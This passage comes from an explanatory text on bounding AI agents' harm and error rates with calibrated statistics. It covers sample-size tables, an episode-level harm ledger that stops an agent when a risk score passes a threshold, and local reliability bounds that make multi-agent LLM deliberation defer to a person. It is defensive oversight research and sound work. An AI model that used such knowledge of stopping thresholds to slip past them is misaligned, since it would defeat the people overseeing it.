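| Permitted error rate | Cases for a guarantee on average | Cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (trivial) | 9 | 29 |
| 1% (serious) | 99 | 299 |
| 0.01% (ruinous) | 9,999 | 29,956 |

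A single ruinous error raises the number of cases needed from 29,956 to about 47,400. A firm with 5,000 requests a year would need six years to collect even the smaller number. It would probably change its model several times in that period, and cases from the old models might no longer be comparable.

If ruinous errors are possible only in transfers above €5,000, the firm can concentrate on those. If they make up 2% of requests, a ruinous error rate of 0.01% over all requests equals a rate of 0.5% among large transfers. Guaranteeing that rate on average takes 199 labelled cases. Collecting these in normal operation still takes almost 10,000 requests, but the bookkeeper has to check only 199, and the strict threshold applies only to large transfers.

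If even this is too much, the firm can require the owner's approval for every large transfer. The agent then can't make one on its own, so the firm doesn't need a statistical bound on how often the agent would wrongly do so.

The harm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per episode. If every episode has 20 actions and exactly one is harmful, the rate is 5% per action and 100% per episode. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a *harm ledger* for the whole episode, with categories such as financial, irreversible and privacy-related actions. A harmful event stays on the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage.

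Their method stops the agent when a risk score passes a calibrated threshold. The loss is whether any harm occurred before that point. They compared it with a method that limits the harm rate per action. In three of the four settings they report, the per-action method met its limit, but the share of episodes with harm was the same as with no control (13.3% in two settings and 22.5% in the third). Calibrating on the ledger kept average episode harm below the limit, though at strict limits their method stopped almost every episode.

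Their main experiments count any harm as a loss of 1, regardless of severity. The definition allows a graded loss, but the limit still can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.2% with the 492 calibration episodes they had for each model.

### Acting only where similar cases went well

An agent could also estimate its reliability separately for each request, using the most similar past cases. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, do this for three LLMs that discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the program describes the discussion by two numbers: the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the next one. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 calibration questions with the closest numbers and computes a lower bound on the chance that the leading answer is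 right:

(share of the k nearest cases that were right) − (allowance for differences between cases) − √(log(400)/(2k)).

The last term accounts for chance. The 400 is four rounds times three neighbourhood sizes, divided by 0.03, the tolerated probability that any of these bounds is wrong. With 512 neighbours, the term is 7.6 percentage points. If 500 of them were right and the allowance is 2 points, the bound is about 88%. The system gives its answer if the bound reaches a required level. If the bound stays below that level in all four rounds, a person takes over.

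The guarantee limits the probability that the system acts and is wrong to at most the sum of three parts: the 3% for wrong bounds, the error rate permitted when the bound is right, and an allowance for information that the two numbers leave out, which Wang and colleagues set at 2%. Neither the 3% nor the 2% follows from the data alone, because the guarantee also assumes that nearby cases have similar success rates and that two numbers describe a discussion well enough. The researchers propose checks that can expose bad assumptions but can't prove that the assumptions hold.

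The chance term rules out strict promises. Even if all 512 neighbours were right and matched perfectly, the bound would be only 92.4%. A total limit of 10% wrong actions leaves 5% for the middle part, which requires a bound of 95%. The system can never reach that bound with these neighbourhood sizes.

In the main experiments, the limits were much looser:

| Benchmark | Error rate if the system always gives its final answer | Limit on wrong actions | Questions answered | Wrong actions, share of all questions |
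|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 2.3% |
| BBH | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 3.2% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 9.4% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 2.7% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the method made only 9% to 12% of the permitted errors on the first four benchmarks. But a system that always answers would also have met every limit, because its error rate is below each one. The low rates of wrong actions are useful measurements, but the guaranteed limits are much looser.

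On those four benchmarks, the local method and a simple confidence threshold differed in accuracy by at most 0.4 points when they answered the same share of questions. The local method adds a way to set the threshold from a declared limit, instead of searching for a good one on each task.

The method is most cautious where data are scarce. MuSR has only 756 questions, half of which were used for training and calibration, and the system answered any questions in only two of ten random splits. If a user at the invoice firm made unusual requests, there would be few similar past cases, so the assistant would pass most of that user's requests to a person.
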